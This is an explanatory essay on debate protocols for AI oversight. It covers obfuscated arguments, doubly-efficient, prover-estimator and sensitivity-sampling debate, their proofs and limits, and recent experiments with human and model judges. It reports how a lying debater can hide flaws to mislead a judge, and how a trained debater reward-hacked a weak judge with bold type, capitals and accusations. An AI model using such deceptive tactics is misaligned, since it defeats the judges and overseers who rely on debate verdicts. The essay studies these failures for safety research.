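Defenders of the theory reply that the complexity classes are an analogy for how far a judge can reach. A judge limited to P can settle problems in PSPACE by listening to a debate, so debate might also help a person judge far more than they can check alone. The person doesn't have to resemble a polynomial-time algorithm. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet people can solve an instance with fewer than ten brackets, and they can't multiply a trillion numbers even though multiplication is in P. Researchers also tend to trust a learning algorithm more if it provably works under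 ideal conditions, even when those conditions never hold in practice.

This is a good reason to study debate, but not to trust its verdicts. To trust them, we need to know what happens when the honest debater has no more computing power than the liar.

### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge, is prime. Bob knows this is false because a fast primality test shows the number is composite. Alice argues that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he disputes one half, Alice splits that half the same way.

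Bob would have to find a factor to pick the right half every time, and no known algorithm can do that for such a number in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If he guesses instead, the range takes about a thousand halvings, so his chance of guessing right every time is below 1 in 2^1000. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. She has produced an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

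In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano used this number to explain why the judge can't just believe Bob when he says there must be an error somewhere. Bob's case rests on a proof that the primality test is correct, and Alice can reply that this proof also contains an error she can't locate. Any step of Bob's proof that the judge checks will be right, but so will almost any step of Alice's argument.

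They doubted that factoring would fool a judge. Bob could explain that errors in his proof are much easier to find than factors, so the failure to find an error supports his argument but not Alice's. They were more worried about arguments where the difference in difficulty is less obvious, which had come up when they tested debate with people. The debates were about physics questions, such as how a ball on a string moves, and the liar could apparently construct an obfuscated argument for every question in the study.

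The liar picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The liar then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer. If the answer is wrong, the error is about equally likely to be in the sub-claim or the implication. After 20 such splits, the error could be in any of about a million places, and the liar doesn't know which.

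Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano drew two of them as trees of claims. Each had around 30 claims with less than half the tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim at the end of a branch to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

They concluded that if the debaters are limited to P, the judge can trust only claims in MA, which is like NP except that the verifier may toss coins while checking the certificate. MA is far below PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination. They think this loss matters in practice because experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something even when they can't give an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

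### Writing out the whole computation

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her entire computation in steps that a person could judge. As in the debate about a circuit's gates, Bob names one faulty step and the judge checks only that one. An honest Bob can always find the fault, because finding it takes only about as long as the computation did. A lying Alice gains nothing from unlimited computing power, because she must still write out every step. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out every factor, she would have to write more than 10^300 lines.

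The table lists the resources needed for a computation that takes *T* steps and uses human judgments on questions of length *l*, leaving out constant factors.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computation uses *S* bits of memory | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant |
| The judge can cross-examine | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Constant |
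| The judge can cross-examine, and human answers vary | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

The last row allows for people who don't always give the same answer. For example, suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because its method has a clear flaw. She has to state the probability that a person would agree the flaw is there, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people and checks whether about 3/4 of them agree. *K* measures how much small errors in these probabilities can change the final result. If every probability is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *K* percentage points.

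A constant number of judgments can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the constants in the written protocol require about 20 million samples for the disputed step. The theorem shows that the number of judgments doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many people to ask. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem in Lean, with different constants.

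The main restriction is that an honest Alice must be able to write out the whole computation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the same work, explains why this may be impossible for a trained model. The model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from an enormous amount of training data, and a version of its reasoning that people could judge might be as long as that data.

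Letting Alice write her argument in steps that only an AI system can judge could save work, but it brings back obfuscated arguments. Bob disputes one step, and Alice expands only that step into smaller ones. If each of 1,000 steps would expand into 1,000 smaller ones, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But she can now state answers to 1,000 hard sub-questions that neither debater can solve, and get just one of them wrong.

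The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve such questions. In the factoring example, he could multiply two large primes himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she says "no", he reveals the factor. For this test, Bob must be able to create a problem with a hidden solution that looks like the ones in the debate. He can't do this for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions. A reader asked what would happen if Alice said she didn't know. The reply was that her answer would count against her only if the two problems were similarly difficult, and that nobody knew how to define similar difficulty in a useful way.

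### Asking Bob for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The protocol dates from 2025, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes". Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw with Bob's probability.
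2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into *q* sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. The protocol draws one combination at random and works out what it implies for the question. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
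4. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. At the last level, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.

Suppose Alice makes a false claim that depends on ten sub-claims all being true. Exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob therefore gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and each sub-claim a probability of 90 per cent. Alice picks a sub-claim at random and says that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times out of ten, the person finds the sub-claim true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. She also gets no reward in the first step, because Bob's first estimate was correct.

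Now suppose all ten sub-claims are true and Bob is lying. He can still say the same thing, that one of the ten is false and he doesn't know which. His estimate for the whole claim is as wrong as it can be, yet Alice gains only 0.1 by challenging a sub-claim. With more levels, he can make his error on each sub-claim even smaller.

The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions aren't too sensitive to errors in their sub-claims. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. If an argument needs all ten of its sub-claims to hold, ρ is 10. If a drug counts as effective when most studies support it, and two thirds of them do, ρ is about 4. The possible rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so an honest Alice can recover all her earlier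 losses once Bob's probabilities are compared with a human judgment.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable argument at each of *d* levels. If she lies, some Bob with moderately more computing power can limit her average reward to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. So if training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds as well as he can to Alice's strategy, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error chosen in advance. For ε = 1 per cent, she answers more than 95 per cent of questions correctly.

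This guarantee is an average over the questions used in training, so, like a random test of an oracle's answers, it doesn't protect the user on the one question that matters most. The proof constructs the right Bob by starting with equal probabilities and adjusting them whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. This requires knowing the truth, so the proof doesn't show how to find him when the truth is unknown. AISI suspects that the proof can't avoid an exponential-time step of this kind. Bob's computing time also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims. For ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion.

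The definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem was wrong. It used the probability of each sub-claim given the others instead of each sub-claim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

If an honest Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses, so the protocol rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. This particularly affects mathematical proofs, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and using debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence.

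But even arguments from evidence usually have a weak point. AISI notes that most real computations contain at least one unstable step, such as the initial decision about what the question means. An argument can also look much more stable than it is. For example, ten studies that support a drug may all rely on the same faulty data.

### Sampling the sub-claims that matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for each question. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be.

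1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks it into *q* sub-claims and says which are true. By the agreed rule, these answers must imply her answer to the question, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it by repeating steps 2 and 3.
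5. After *d* levels, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her and loses otherwise.

Bob's measure is fractional block sensitivity. He gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight.

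Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on a majority vote of 99 sub-claims, and she says that 66 are true. A majority needs 50, so her conclusion can be false only if at least 17 of those 66 are false. Bob therefore gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the others zero, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If her conclusion is false, he picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 17/66, or about 26 per cent, without needing to know which ones are false.

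The same reasoning works for any rule. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob's total weight is at most ρ, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has a false claim to defend at the next level. Over *d* levels, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−*d*). An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every sub-claim and her argument stays within the limit.

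In the example, three levels give Bob at least a 1 in 58.5 chance of catching a lie. Repeating the debate 60 times raises that chance to at least 64 per cent, and repeating it 268 times raises it to at least 99 per cent. Each debate ends with a single human judgment, while the full tree has 99^3, or 970,299, sub-claims at the bottom. The table compares this example with other three-level arguments in which each claim has 99 sub-claims.

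| What Alice says | ρ | ρ^3 | Debates for a 99% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 1.98 | 7.8 | 34 |
| 66 are true, and a majority is enough | 3.88 | 58.5 | 268 |
| 50 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all must be | 99 | 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

When every sub-claim must hold, it would be quicker to check the whole tree than to run random debates. Alice's argument about RSA-2048 has this structure. If she splits the possible factors into 99 ranges and says that none contains a factor, Bob objects to the argument's sensitivity and wins at once. He would also win against an honest Alice who used the same argument about a number that really is prime.

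These counts are for a human judge who never errs. If people wrongly contradicted an honest Alice 1 per cent of the time, she would have about a 93 per cent chance of losing at least one of 268 debates.

Li and colleagues point out two advantages over prover-estimator debate. First, Bob can follow the same instructions against every possible Alice, whereas an estimator's best strategy depends on Alice's. Each debater therefore has a dominant strategy, one that works whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Second, the guarantee holds for every question on which Alice lies, not just on average. The class of problems is no larger, though, because ρ-stability and a fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ are the same condition. The robustness that a single prover needs for spot-checks is the special case of this condition in which every judgment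 has the same weight.

They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Suppose the judgments at the bottom of the tree are all about different questions, and every step in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Then any protocol that errs with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* judgments to check the conclusion. With 66 of 99 sub-claims true at each of three levels and an error of 1 per cent, it needs at least 58 judgments.

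The reason is similar to that for the claim that a black box answers "yes" to an odd number of questions. There is some set of judgments whose reversal would make the conclusion false, and a checker that makes only *m* queries has at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of looking at least at one of them. This is true even if Bob is honest and everyone can see the whole tree.

The limit counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment for the same tree, but Alice has to write out all 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom, and Bob has to check them. A better protocol would have to use something about human judgment besides its answers to questions, or exploit the limits on Alice's computing power. Li and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

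### Experiments with debate

In most experiments, language models hold a short debate and a weaker model or a person picks the winner. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. According to Li and colleagues, experiments from 2023 and 2024 gave some evidence that debate helps certain weak language models judge other models' answers more accurately.

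More recent results depend heavily on who is judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expert knowledge to assess. It reports five experiments with 507 people in total, and more than 40 with language models as judges. People corrected their judgments after a debate but not after consultancy, where their accuracy did not change significantly (51.25 to 48.75 per cent). For the weaker language models, the effect of debate ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy, and in most settings their gains were not comparable to people's. This is a problem for developers who want a model as the judge because training needs far more verdicts than people can give.

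*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) looked for the conditions under which a weak model benefits from debate. It used programming and logic tasks whose answers a program can check, so the researchers knew who was right. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate was significantly better than consultancy in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

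Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge's rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points after a critique. A developer could therefore test a particular pair of models for both conditions before relying on debate. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

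*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate during training and found that rebuttals did help. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's reward comes from another model's verdict. The model can learn to win this judge's approval without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. With a deliberately weakened judge, verdicts stayed most reliable when Alice answered, Bob criticised and Alice replied, less reliable without the reply, and least reliable when Alice spoke alone. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as a stronger judge who heard only the answer and the criticism. The reply gave no advantage in preliminary tests with the stronger judge.

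These debates had at most three speeches, so they don't test whether Bob can deal with a flaw buried among thousands of sub-claims. They do show that a debater rewarded by a weak judge's verdict may learn to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against her opponent, as the trained Alice began to do in her reply.
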